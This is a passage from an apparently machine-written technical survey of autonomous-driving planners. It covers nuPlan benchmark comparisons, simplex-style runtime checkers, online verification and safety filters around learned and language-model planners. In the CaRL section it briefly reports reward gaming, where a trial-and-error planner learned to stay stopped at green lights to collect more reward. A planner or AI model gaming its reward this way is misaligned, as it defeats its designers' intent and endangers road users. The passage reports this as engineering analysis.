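Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from simplified traffic, but the last two columns suggest another explanation. The nuPlan-R scores are within about two points of those for replayed traffic, in which other vehicles don't react at all. This could happen if the vehicles in nuPlan-R mostly do what they did in the recording. Learned planners would then gain because the scene stays close to the driving they were trained to imitate, whether or not they are better at dealing with other drivers.

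The objection about IDM also applies to nuPlan-R, because its traffic and Diffusion Planner use the same type of model. One older learned planner, RasterModel, lost one or two points on both sets. Still, nuPlan-R shows that the ranking on hard cases depends on how the other cars behave, so a lead in IDM traffic alone isn't good evidence that rules handle hard cases better.

### Better rules

In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) examined whether the hard cases were too hard for rules or whether PDM-Closed lacked some basic abilities. PDM-Closed chooses its centreline once, at the start of a run. Their rule-based planner, RAD, searches for one again at every step and also considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones. It adds manoeuvres taken from recorded human driving and favours trajectories that end closer to the destination. If something blocks the way, RAD reduces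 the penalties for driving against traffic or leaving the drivable area, so it could go round the double-parked van.

These changes raised the score from 75.2 to 80.5 on Test14-hard in IDM traffic, and from 42 to 72 on InterPlan, which adds obstacles, extra traffic and new destinations to nuPlan scenarios. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) also reports scores for individual InterPlan situations, which show where PDM-Closed had done badly. A version with a stronger emergency brake than the original's scored 74 when it only had to edge past a parked vehicle, but 9 when it had to overtake one and 0 when crashed cars blocked the road.

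Ghosh and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty in these benchmarks is geometric, and their results support this. But InterPlan has only 80 scenarios, and RAD's improvement isn't due to hand-written rules alone, because its extra manoeuvres come from data.

They also trained a learned planner, LAD, around a small language model. It receives lanes and objects as data instead of camera images, chooses from a fixed set of trajectories and can add a short description of what the car is doing. LAD scored 70.8 on Test14-hard, slightly more than earlier learned planners in their comparison, and 40 on InterPlan. The language training added only about two points, while a much simpler change, including stationary objects such as cones and barriers in the planner's inputs, added almost nine. Some of the gap between learned and written planners may therefore come from differences in the information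 they receive. Combining RAD and LAD gave 81.4 on Test14-hard and 74 on InterPlan, hardly more than RAD alone.

### Learning by trial and error

Most of these learned planners imitate recorded drivers. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a planner by trial and error on 500 million simulated steps. The planner earns a reward for each bit of the route it completes. Breaking a lesser rule, such as a speed limit, reduces the reward, while a collision ends the run, so the planner can't earn any more.

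A poorly chosen reward can lead a planner to learn the wrong behavior. An earlier design rewarded the car for having the right speed at every moment, including zero at a red light. Some versions of the planner learned to stay stopped when the light turned green, because another red light would soon bring more reward. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this by limiting the total reward for the route.

CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, compared with 92.8 and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. CaRL took 14 milliseconds per decision, and PDM-Closed took 104. CaRL's inputs were overhead images of the scene, drawn from perfect information.

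Le Large and colleagues report that GIGAFLOW, a planner trained by driving among copies of itself, scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, without training on any nuPlan data. So a purely learned planner has overtaken the rule-based PDM-Closed on the benchmark whose results first favored rules.

Mosaic, by Le Large and colleagues, runs PDM-Closed alongside a learned planner that has its own rule-based processing. It discards any proposal that would cause a crash and picks the best of the rest. The table compares it with the other planners in IDM traffic, where all of them work from a map and accurate object positions.

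| Planner | Decision-making | Ordinary cases (Val14) | Hard cases (Test14-hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best planner | hand-written | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| RAD | mostly hand-written | 92.3 | 80.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| LAD | imitation | 78.4 | 70.8 |
| CaRL | trial and error | 90.6 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | trial and error | 93.8 | – |
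| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | both | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| RAD-LAD | both | 92.4 | 81.4 |
| Mosaic | both | 94.2 | – |

Imitation alone still performs worse than the best rules in this kind of traffic. Rule-based refinement, which scores variations on the network's proposal and picks the best, adds at least ten points to Diffusion Planner's score. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves such systems out of its comparison because their scores make it hard to tell how good the learned part is. That is fair for measuring learning, but passengers care about how well the whole system drives.

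The top scores differ very little. Mosaic leads GIGAFLOW by 0.4 points, a gap that four or five complete failures in the 1,118 scenarios would account for. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 collisions that Mosaic still caused and found that no planner could have avoided ten of them. In five of those ten, the run began in or just before an unavoidable crash. The other five involved phantom or unstable objects in the data.

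### Textbook planners with imperfect perception

Look's November 2026 study tests whether hand-written planners do well only because nuPlan gives them perfect information. It uses UniAD, an end-to-end model that detects objects, predicts their movements and plans a trajectory from camera images. The study keeps UniAD's perception unchanged and replaces only its learned planner, so both planners work from the same imperfect detections, without a detailed map.

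The replacements were 16 planners built from textbook methods. Each combined one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to choose the timing and adjust the path. Look tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from real drives and inserts extra cars. The HUGSIM score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a rating for safety and comfort. None of the planners had been tuned for this simulator.

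UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. The 16 textbook planners averaged about 33.5, and nine of them beat UniAD's, so replacing a learned planner with an arbitrary textbook one hardly helps. The best textbook planner scored 41.8. It searches for a path that the car can physically drive round stationary obstacles, then optimises the car's steering and speed. Another planner that used the same optimisation with a different path search scored 41.0, so the best result was probably not luck.

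| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Steering at the ego vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner in 13. Across all 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182. The textbook planner completed 31 of these with the same perception, so better planning could have prevented those crashes. In another 131 of the 182, both planners hit a car, and the study can't show whether perception or planning caused the crashes.

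The textbook planner was slower at first, but its lead was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds, so caution alone doesn't explain the lead. It had no advantage against cars that steered at it, because UniAD didn't predict the swerve. Without a map, the textbook planner also left the route more often in turns.

The study is good evidence that rules can beat a learned planner without perfect perception. But UniAD dates from 2023, and Look tested no other end-to-end model this way. A newer one, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios with its own learned planner. HUGSIM also doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which may inflate the score of a planner that tends to drive around stopped cars.

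### What the scores say about road safety

The runs in Val14 last less than five hours in total and would cover less than 160 miles even if every car drove at 15 m/s (54 km/h) throughout. The human drivers in the IIHS study of Waymo's crash record had about one crash per 250,000 miles, so a planner could finish Val14 without a collision and still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

Collisions in these tests also don't prove that a planner would be dangerous on real roads. PDM-Closed caused 25 collisions in reactive traffic, which would be a very high rate for a real car, but researchers choose the scenarios for particular kinds of situation, and some collisions come from errors in the data.

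Even in simulation, a planner with a higher score can cause more collisions. When Le Large and colleagues removed the collision check from Mosaic, it caused 40 collisions and scored 92.8, while PDM-Closed caused 25 and scored 92.2. Better progress or comfort across hundreds of runs can outweigh 15 extra collisions. A rulebook that put collisions first would have ranked PDM-Closed above this version of Mosaic.

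The simulator also leaves out much of what makes driving dangerous. nuPlan contains no night driving or heavy rain, and its pedestrians never react to the car. If the simulated car drives faster than the human driver did, objects can suddenly appear in front of it because the recording car hadn't yet detected them. A 15-second run can't show a problem that builds up over an hour across a fleet, such as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut.

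Few of these planners have driven a real car. Jaeger and colleagues leave real-car tests to future work. In *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving*, Gariboldi, Corno and Jin (2024) ran a planner partly inspired by PDM-Closed and PDM-Open on a small electric shuttle in real traffic. They report stable driving, especially below 15 km/h, but no crash rate. In 2016, nuTonomy's taxis carried passengers with a safety driver on board, but Dauner and colleagues later wrote that real-world use remained a significant challenge for rule-based planners.

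Waymo's crash record is much better evidence about safety, but it covers the whole system, so it can't show how much the written rules contributed.

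## Putting rule-based checks around a learned planner

Several of the best planners in the nuPlan tests add hand-written checks to a learned planner, but those checks have no safety proof. A stricter design is meant to provide a proof while keeping the learned planner's skill. Nobody can yet verify a realistic learned driving system from end to end, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends checking such systems while they run, as well as testing them beforehand.

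### A planner, a checker and a fallback

Engineers call the basic design the *simplex architecture*, which Eberhart and colleagues describe as having three parts. An advanced controller, which can be a learned planner, drives most of the time. A baseline controller's only task is to keep the car safe. A decision module monitors the situation and hands control to the baseline controller when safety becomes critical. In a version based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the decision module checks the safe distance and the baseline controller carries out the proper response.

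With this design, engineers only need proofs about the checker and the fallback, which are small. They can then retrain or replace the planner without starting the safety argument again.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this holds. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and the planner can keep submitting proposals until one passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one of the first k is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50.

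The checker avoids this problem if it works out the whole set of acceptable actions first, and engineers limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. That limit still holds even if the planner always picks the worst action in the set. The planner must also be unable to bypass the checker and control the steering or brakes directly.

### One cycle of online verification

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes a checker of this kind, which Pek developed with Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW. The software verifies each planned trajectory while the car is driving, unlike offline synthesis, which constructs a controller beforehand. It is meant to guarantee that the car never causes a crash as long as everyone else obeys the law.

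Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 metres behind the double-parked van, travelling at 10 m/s, and can brake at 4 m/s². The planner proposes to pull out and pass. The checker then goes through four steps:

1. **Predict every lawful movement.** An oncoming car is also travelling at 10 m/s, under a limit of 50 km/h. It might brake hard or speed up to the limit. If it can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 4 m/s², in four seconds it will be between 6 and 54 metres further along. The checker treats that whole stretch as occupied. This is a *reachable set*, and it grows with every second of prediction.
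2. **Find the states in which the car can stay safe indefinitely.** These include standing still behind the van and following another car at a safe distance.
3. **Find the last moment to react.** The ego vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it can follow the planner's proposal for another 17.5 metres, or 1.75 seconds, before it has to brake (less in practice, to allow for reaction time).
4. **Compute a fail-safe trajectory from that moment.** Here the car would brake and stop behind the van. The trajectory has to avoid every occupied stretch and end in one of the permanently safe states.

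If all this succeeds in time, the checker stores the first part of the proposal and the fail-safe trajectory, and the car starts to carry out the proposal. The rest of the pass needs no approval yet. As the car gets closer to the van, the checker has to find a new fail-safe trajectory that either still stops behind the van or completes the pass whatever the oncoming car lawfully does. If it can't find one, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it stored earlier. The planner keeps making proposals, and the car returns to normal driving as soon as the checker approves one.

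The proof is by induction. The car starts in a safe state, such as parked. In each cycle, either the checker approves a new proposal that comes with its own fail-safe trajectory, or the car follows the previous fail-safe trajectory. That trajectory is still valid because it was based on a prediction that included everything other road users could lawfully do. It is stored in a separate memory, so it would be available even if the checker's computer failed.

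TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* explains that the software looks three to six seconds ahead and saves time by using simplified models of other road users. Each model can move more freely than the real car or pedestrian, so its reachable set includes every position the real one could reach. The simplification therefore makes the car more cautious but doesn't weaken the proof. In a scene with four other vehicles, Pek's program took less than 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the prediction, to compute the permanently safe states and test where a trajectory ended.

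### Foam cars and recorded traffic

In August 2018, Pek's team ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series on a closed test site. For some runs they wrote a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored obstacles. In one run it accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car. The fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. In another run, at 13 m/s, the checker let the planner continue for longer before steering the BMW into the next lane. At higher speeds a car can often swerve later than it can brake, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. For safety, the car's software simulated all moving vehicles and walking pedestrians.

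Pek also applied the checker to traffic recorded around Munich. In one scene, the car had to turn left across a cycle lane and oncoming traffic. The checker held it at the junction until a cyclist had passed, then let it turn ahead of the oncoming cars. When Pek substituted a planner that ignored all other road users, the car still turned safely, braking at up to 6 m/s² and standing still for less than two seconds. In a scene with a pedestrian, the car averaged a slightly higher speed with this planner than with a sensible one, 6.36 m/s against 6.09 m/s. These results support the claim that safety doesn't depend on the planner, although the recorded road users couldn't react to the car's abrupt braking.

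The pedestrian scene also shows how much depends on the word "lawfully". A man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then crosses in front of the car. Pek's definition makes it unlawful for pedestrians to cross in front of passing vehicles, so the usual prediction would not have included his crossing. Pek removed that restriction before the test and suggests that another module could determine when to remove it on the road. That module would have to predict which pedestrians are about to break the law, and the proof doesn't cover that prediction. Removing the restriction for everyone would force the car to slow down for every person on the pavement.

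### Checking a language model's suggestions

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) put a similar checker around a large language model in *SANDRA*. Their software describes the traffic scene in words and prompts the model for its three best actions, in order. Each action combines a speed choice (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, left or right).

The software translates each action into temporal logic. For example, "Stop" becomes FG(standing still), which means that the car eventually stops and stays stopped. The software can also add formal traffic rules for safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits. It then calculates every state the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. If this set is empty at any moment, the action is impossible and the software tries the next one. If all three fail, the car carries out a fail-safe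 plan.

In one example, the car is approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the passenger has told it to "drive faster". GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. Its second suggestion was to move there at the same speed. The checker rejected both because the car ahead would have been in the way. It accepted the third suggestion, to slow down and stay in lane, but this also failed when the traffic rules were added. The car was already too close to the one ahead to restore the safe distance without violating the rule against unnecessary braking. The rules had no ranking to resolve the conflict, so the car made a fail-safe stop.

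Lin and colleagues compute the set for a simplified car that can do things a real one can't, which makes the set slightly too large. An empty set therefore proves that an action won't work, but the real car may be unable to carry out an action whose set is non-empty. The guarantee has to come from the fail-safe plan, which the software computes in parallel.

SANDRA was compared with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check, in 90 simulated motorway runs of six seconds each. The averages below cover three traffic settings.

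| System | What the check assumes about others | Traffic rules in check | Runs without collision | Time steps on fallback | Distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | – | – | 67 of 90 | – | 105 m |
| SANDRA | most likely movement | no | 72 of 90 | 7% | 102 m |
| SANDRA | most likely movement | yes | 89 of 90 | 25% | 75 m |
| SANDRA | every lawful movement | no | 90 of 90 | 6% | 96 m |
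| SANDRA | every lawful movement | yes | 90 of 90 | 26% | 76 m |

Considering every lawful movement eliminated the collisions and reduced the distance driven only slightly. Adding the traffic rules reduced it much more, because the car then spent about a quarter of the time on its fallback, hard braking. Lin and colleagues attribute this largely to the simulator, which usually started the car too close to the one ahead. Even with the strictest check, the car obeyed all three traffic rules and avoided collisions in only about 20 of every 30 time steps.

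The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a small local model took 0.67. The simulated car needed a decision every 0.2 seconds. Checking all twelve possible actions was also faster than waiting for the model's answer, so the checker could find a safe action by itself, and the model's contribution was to rank the options. Fine-tuning helped with the ranking. On recorded urban traffic, a fine-tuned model's first suggestion passed the basic safety check more than 99% of the time.

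### Proofs that adjust to the brakes

Like RSS, these checkers need a value for the car's own braking, and a value low enough to be safe on ice is too cautious for dry roads. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves safety with symbols in place of the unknown values, and lets the controller narrow the range of possible values as the car drives. A *shield* is another name for a safety filter that overrides unsafe actions.

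Their main example is a train that has to stop before a certain point on the track. Its real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration, θ is how strongly the train responds and φ is a constant disturbance, such as a slight slope. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is sure to brake at no less than

(lowest possible θ) × B − (highest possible φ)

Suppose the train is travelling at 30 m/s and B is 1 m/s². At first, θ is known only to be at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.1, so the guaranteed braking is 0.6 m/s² and the train needs 750 metres to stop. Measurements during the journey show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05. The guaranteed braking rises to 0.85 m/s², and the stopping distance falls to about 530 metres. The shield can now let the learned controller accelerate in places where it would previously have forced the train to brake.

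Engineers don't need a new proof after each measurement, because the original one covers every permitted value of the bounds. They do have to prove that tighter bounds can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, and that each formula for updating the bounds is statistically sound. Because the measurements are noisy, a bound has a small chance of being wrong, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

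Feng and colleagues also handle a track whose slope varies. If engineers know how quickly the slope can change, they can measure it at one point and bound its value nearby, though the bound loosens as the train moves away from that point. For a car, this would be a finer version of the switching between sets of road conditions that Koopman and colleagues proposed for RSS.

The estimates in the first example assume that θ, though unknown, is constant and that the measurement noise follows a normal distribution with a known spread. If the brakes overheat after the shield has tightened its bounds on θ, the real θ may fall below the supposed minimum, and the train would need more room than the shield has left.

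### What the checker doesn't cover

Pek's checker receives the same list of obstacles as the planner, so neither accounts for a pedestrian missing from the list. The checker does allow for errors in the positions of listed obstacles, based on the standard deviations that the tracking software reports. If it allows one standard deviation each way, a normally distributed error will exceed the allowance about a third of the time.

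Giving the safety layer separate sensing can help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes tests in the CARLA simulator in which researchers made the learned driver unable to detect an obstacle in its lane. The car crashed in every run with the learned driver alone, but braked in time when a safety layer still detected the obstacle. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that the planner and the fallback may not be independent, because they may share sensors, power or processors. It adds that the decision module may detect a hazard too late for the fallback to work.

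No checker can fully make up for missing information. Wan and colleagues prove this for two situations that produce the same sensor readings but require different decisions, such as a van with a child hidden behind it and a van with nobody there. If the checker lets the car drive past at normal speed in 90% of the cases where nobody is there, it will also let the car do so in at least 90% of the cases where the child is there. Engineers can improve on this only by getting more information, for example by having the car edge out for a better view, or by finding an action that is safe in both situations, such as passing slowly.

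**Progress.** Like plain RSS, these checks let the car wait behind the van all day. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly guard against collisions and leaving the road, and don't check whether the car can still complete its trip. In the CARLA tests of *Synergistic Simplex*, each run ended when the car stopped for the obstacle, so the car never finished its route. In another test, the safety layer reported the obstacle to the planner, and the car often found a way to continue.

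*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a trade-off between how gentle the fallback is and how often the car has to use it. At 10 m/s, a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 25 metres, so the car behind the van must start braking early, perhaps just before the oncoming lane clears. A hard stop at 8 m/s² takes about 6 metres, which gives the planner longer to find a safe way past, but if it fails, the stop is uncomfortable for the passengers.

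### A filter whose premises could be checked

Simulated tests usually report whether a filter prevented crashes, but not whether the conditions of its safety theorem held. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both for adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. Most of the controllers were learned, and the researchers did not retrain them for the test.

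The filter requires a gap of at least 3 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds at its current speed. Every tenth of a second, it predicts the next gap under several models of the car's weight, the slope and the motor's response. It then changes the controller's command only as much as needed for every model to predict the required gap plus a margin. The researchers set the margin to exceed about 90% of the prediction errors from 500 earlier steps. If no command works or the calculation fails, the car brakes as hard as it can.

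In 2,400 simulated drives of up to 50 seconds, the unfiltered controllers crashed 904 times, and there were no crashes with any of the filters. The new filter's main version kept the required gap throughout 94.3% of the drives, compared with 99.0% for an older design based on control barrier functions.

Zhou and colleagues ran a version designed to match their theorem for 90,000 steps. According to the logs, the theorem's reference model and the correct margin were in place at every step. But the theorem also requires the executed command to meet the safety condition, even when that command comes from the fallback. The fallback took over in 1,224 steps. In 412 of them, the calculation had failed. In the other 812, no command could satisfy every model, so even emergency braking left the safety condition unmet. The real gap was also too short in 439 of those steps. No collisions occurred in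 the fallback steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that result, because one of its premises had failed.

A car can get into this position if it has exactly the required gap and is closing on the car ahead at 8 m/s. Full braking in this simulation is about 4 m/s² for the lighter car. Over the next tenth of a second, braking that hard reduces the required gap by 0.6 metres, but the actual gap shrinks by almost 0.8 metres, so the car violates the condition whatever it does. A filter that checks only the next step can allow the car to get this close.

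The older filter let the safety margin shrink by at most a fifth per step, so it began braking earlier, which probably explains its better record. Pek's method deals with the problem more directly by accepting only proposals that leave a complete fail-safe trajectory available.

The statistical premise was also doubtful. The reference model assumed that the car ahead would keep its speed, and when that car braked, the errors were more than four times the calibrated value. RSS avoids this error by always assuming that the car ahead may brake hard. The filter also had the advantage of exact data on the position and speed of both cars in the test.

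### When the filter steps in too often

Each unnecessary intervention makes the ride worse, and sudden braking can surprise the driver behind. Filters that continually correct a controller can also *chatter*, or switch rapidly back and forth, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026). A simplex design, by contrast, can let the planner drive only in states from which engineers have certified that the fallback will work, so a poor fallback leaves the planner little freedom. For mobile robots, the paper proposes using several fallback controllers and calculating the safe region for the current context.

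In the simplest design that Eberhart and colleagues formalise, the fallback keeps control once it has taken over. Their full simplex version can return control to the planner, and it has separate conditions for taking control and returning it. If the fallback takes over when the gap falls below 40 metres and returns control at 41, a planner that tends to leave short gaps will trigger it again almost at once. Returning control at 50 metres would make switches less frequent, but the car would spend longer on the fallback.

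### Planners that lean on the filter

Pek's thesis includes a planner trained by trial and error to change lanes on a simulated motorway. Its only reward was for staying close to a target speed. While the checker limited it to safe actions, it completed ten drives of more than eight minutes each without a collision. When Pek switched the checker off, the same planner crashed in nine of the ten drives, 30 to 412 seconds after starting.

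Pek presents this as evidence that the checker works, and as an advantage in training, because the planner doesn't have to learn to avoid collisions as well. But even if the guarantee holds for any planner, the risk in cases outside the proof still depends on the planner, and this one offers almost no protection there. If the sensors miss a vehicle, the checker won't reject a path that hits it, and this planner has had no reason to learn to avoid it. A planner that drives well without the checker might at least slow down in an unclear scene.

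### Rules as rewards

Engineers can also build the rules into a planner's training reward, as Jaeger and colleagues did for CaRL. Violation scores and robustness values from signal temporal logic are already numerical, so they can serve as terms in that reward. The trained planner then needs no extra calculation on the road, and it can learn to avoid trouble early instead of relying on a last-second correction.

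But a reward only discourages a planner from breaking a rule and can't prevent it. Suppose a crash loses the planner 1,000 points and every second saved earns one. A planner that maximises its average score will take a shortcut that saves five seconds if it adds less than a 1-in-200 chance of a crash. A higher penalty lowers that limit but never brings it to zero. Even with a well-chosen reward, training only improves average behaviour in the situations the planner has practised, so a good score doesn't prove that the planner will behave safely at a particular junction.

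Engineers can combine rewards and checks by reducing the planner's reward each time the filter steps in during training, so that the planner learns to make proposals that pass. If the filter corrects every dangerous proposal without a penalty, the planner never learns that those proposals were dangerous. After training, engineers can repeat Pek's test in simulation with the filter off to measure how much the planner still depends on it.
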